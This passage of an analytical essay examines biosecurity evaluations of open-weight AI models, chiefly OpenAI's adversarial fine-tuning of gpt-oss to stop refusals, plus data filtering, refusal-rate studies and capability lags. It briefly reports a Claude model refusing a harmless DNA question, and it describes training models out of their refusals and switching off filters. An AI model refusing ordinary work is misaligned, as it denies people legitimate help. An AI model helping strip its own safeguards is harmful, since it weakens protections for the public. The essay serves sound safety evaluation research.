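The rivals had not received the same training, and on OpenAI's own tests they couldn't browse, which made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores 44% on a test and an untuned rival scores 40%, but the same training would lift the rival to 45%. An adversary able to do that training then gains nothing from the release of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The underestimate supports their conclusion that gpt-oss added little hazard, but it also means the open-weight models as a group were more hazardous than their scores in the study suggest.

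Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute risk, since marginal hazard can stay small for each release while the total keeps rising.

### Willingness, knowledge and the use of sources

A tuned model can score higher on a hazard test because it has become more willing to answer, knows more about the subject, or makes better use of sources. A higher score alone therefore does not show that the model has learned more. If it has only stopped refusing, it already had the ability. If it has only become better at using sources, the information is still in the literature and the model is helping people to find and combine it.

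Willingness can have a very large effect on a score. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, then

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions.

Suppose a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 6 right, for a score of 6%. If training makes it answer all 100 with the same accuracy, it will score 60% without having learned anything about the subject.

Something similar happened on OpenAI's long written questions, where the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the expert score. That rise is a poor measure of what the model learned. The released version rarely refused on the other three internal tests, which asked mostly about harmless laboratory work, so fewer refusals can't explain much of any gain there.

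OpenAI can separate willingness to answer from the other causes more directly, because it also tested a version of gpt-oss that it had trained only to stop refusing. Comparing that version with the released one shows the effect of refusals, and comparing it with the fully tuned version shows what the rest of the training added. Gopal and colleagues published no such comparison in 2023, when their training on virology papers appeared to make no difference.

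*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without hazardous text lacked the hazardous knowledge but could still use the information when it was provided, for example by a web search. A model that knows little about a subject can therefore do well on a test that allows browsing, which makes knowledge harder to separate from the use of sources.

This may apply to gpt-oss. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of the short factual questions on SimpleQA correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. The questions are general, so they don't measure its knowledge of biology, but the results show that it could reliably recall little obscure information. According to the model card, this is because smaller models have less world knowledge, and browsing tends to reduce such errors.

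Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to the browsing tool. They also say that the model's biological capabilities increased, but this could mean better recall, reasoning or searching. They do not estimate how much each contributed.

The study by Wallace and colleagues is a poor test of whether training on the literature adds hazard. OpenAI's extra training included practice at browsing and was not continued pretraining on papers. The researchers did not test a model without web access before and after training it on papers alone. They acknowledge that additional pretraining might have raised the scores further, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

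The scores also don't measure how often a model gives false answers, which wasted a lot of people's time in earlier studies. Two models can each get 50% on a test when one responds "I don't know" to the remaining questions and the other gives made-up answers. An adversary who can't recognise a false answer might do better with the first model. Wallace and colleagues mention hallucination rates as a possible difference between models that their comparison did not capture.

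### Does less biology in the original training help?

When OpenAI first trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction and did about equally well on general tests. They trained both models in the same way to stop refusing. The two scored about the same in biology, which suggests that the missing text made little difference.

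Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary might therefore gain little, at least in the short term, from training gpt-oss on more biology text. This fits the negative result from 2023. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody put the missing text back and retested the model. Other differences between the two models could also have hidden the effect of the missing text.

Halving a collection also leaves most of its facts in place. If each document has an independent one-in-two chance of being kept, a fact that appears in five documents will remain in at least one of them about 97% of the time, while a fact that appears in only one will disappear half the time. Halving would therefore mostly remove rare facts, which models are bad at learning anyway. The model would also see other facts less often, which could make them harder to recall, but there is no sign of a large effect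 in the comparison.

Removing selected text had a clearer effect in an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a program to identify harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch without it. The models' useful abilities remained intact, but the amount by which they beat random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. On a test with four options, for example, where guessing gives 25%, a model that had scored 40% would now score 35%.

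These two results are compatible because OpenAI's comparison concerned a broad reduction in biology text, most of it presumably harmless, while Anthropic removed the passages most relevant to its test. Still, removing hazardous data before training is not always a lasting safeguard, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in tests of protein models, reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

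### Newer open-weight models

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss, but most of the official assessments from 2026 measure general or cyber capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, though about eight months behind the leading American models overall. One of CAISI's tests includes research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. It measures scientific reasoning, which is relevant to hazard, but it does not measure hazard itself.

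Epoch AI estimated a shorter delay of about four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. The newsletter adds that the true delay is probably longer, because the estimate uses a generous definition of catching up and closed developers hold back their most capable models. Both estimates combine many subjects, and a model can be further behind in some than in others.

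In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models were still well behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% on one test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. In a simulated attack with 32 stages, Kimi K3 reached stage 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It finished the simulation once in ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The assessment has no biology results, and we can't infer the size of the gap in biology from the gap in cybersecurity, because the two fields depend on different abilities.

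The best evidence on biology comes from SecureBio, which in April 2026 compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, with leading closed and open-weight models. GPT-5.5 was at or near the top on every test with a fixed set of questions and exceeded all the expert scores. SecureBio considered its performance on longer, practical computer tasks strong but less conclusive. In a later summary of more than three years of results, SecureBio found that leading models had passed expert baselines and that scores were still rising.

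If open-weight models are four to eight months behind in biology too, they would have reached GPT-5.5's level between August and December 2026. This is a guess based on the lag in general capability, and SecureBio's questions differ from OpenAI's protocol tests. Still, it makes the finding that gpt-oss fell short of experts a poor guide to the open-weight models people can download now. A model that outscores experts would not necessarily enable an attack, and Turner devotes much of his review to the difference between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

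In recent tests, models varied widely in how often they refused dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Their refusal rates ranged from below 10% to nearly 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the top of that range. Many of the models that seldom refused were old or small, so their answers may not have been any good.

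A model's willingness to answer questions can also change when its ability does not. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers between early October and early November. Most gave steady results, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to answering about 57%. Constantinides also reports on bede.im that a Claude model refused a basic question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week.

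For closed models, testers can now measure how often a model refuses separately from how capable it is. In its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. One early version rarely refused requests on one hazard test when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around the model. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. Both versions were highly capable, so a test of refusals alone would have made the second look far less hazardous. With an open-weight model, the version without safeguards is the more important one to test, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.
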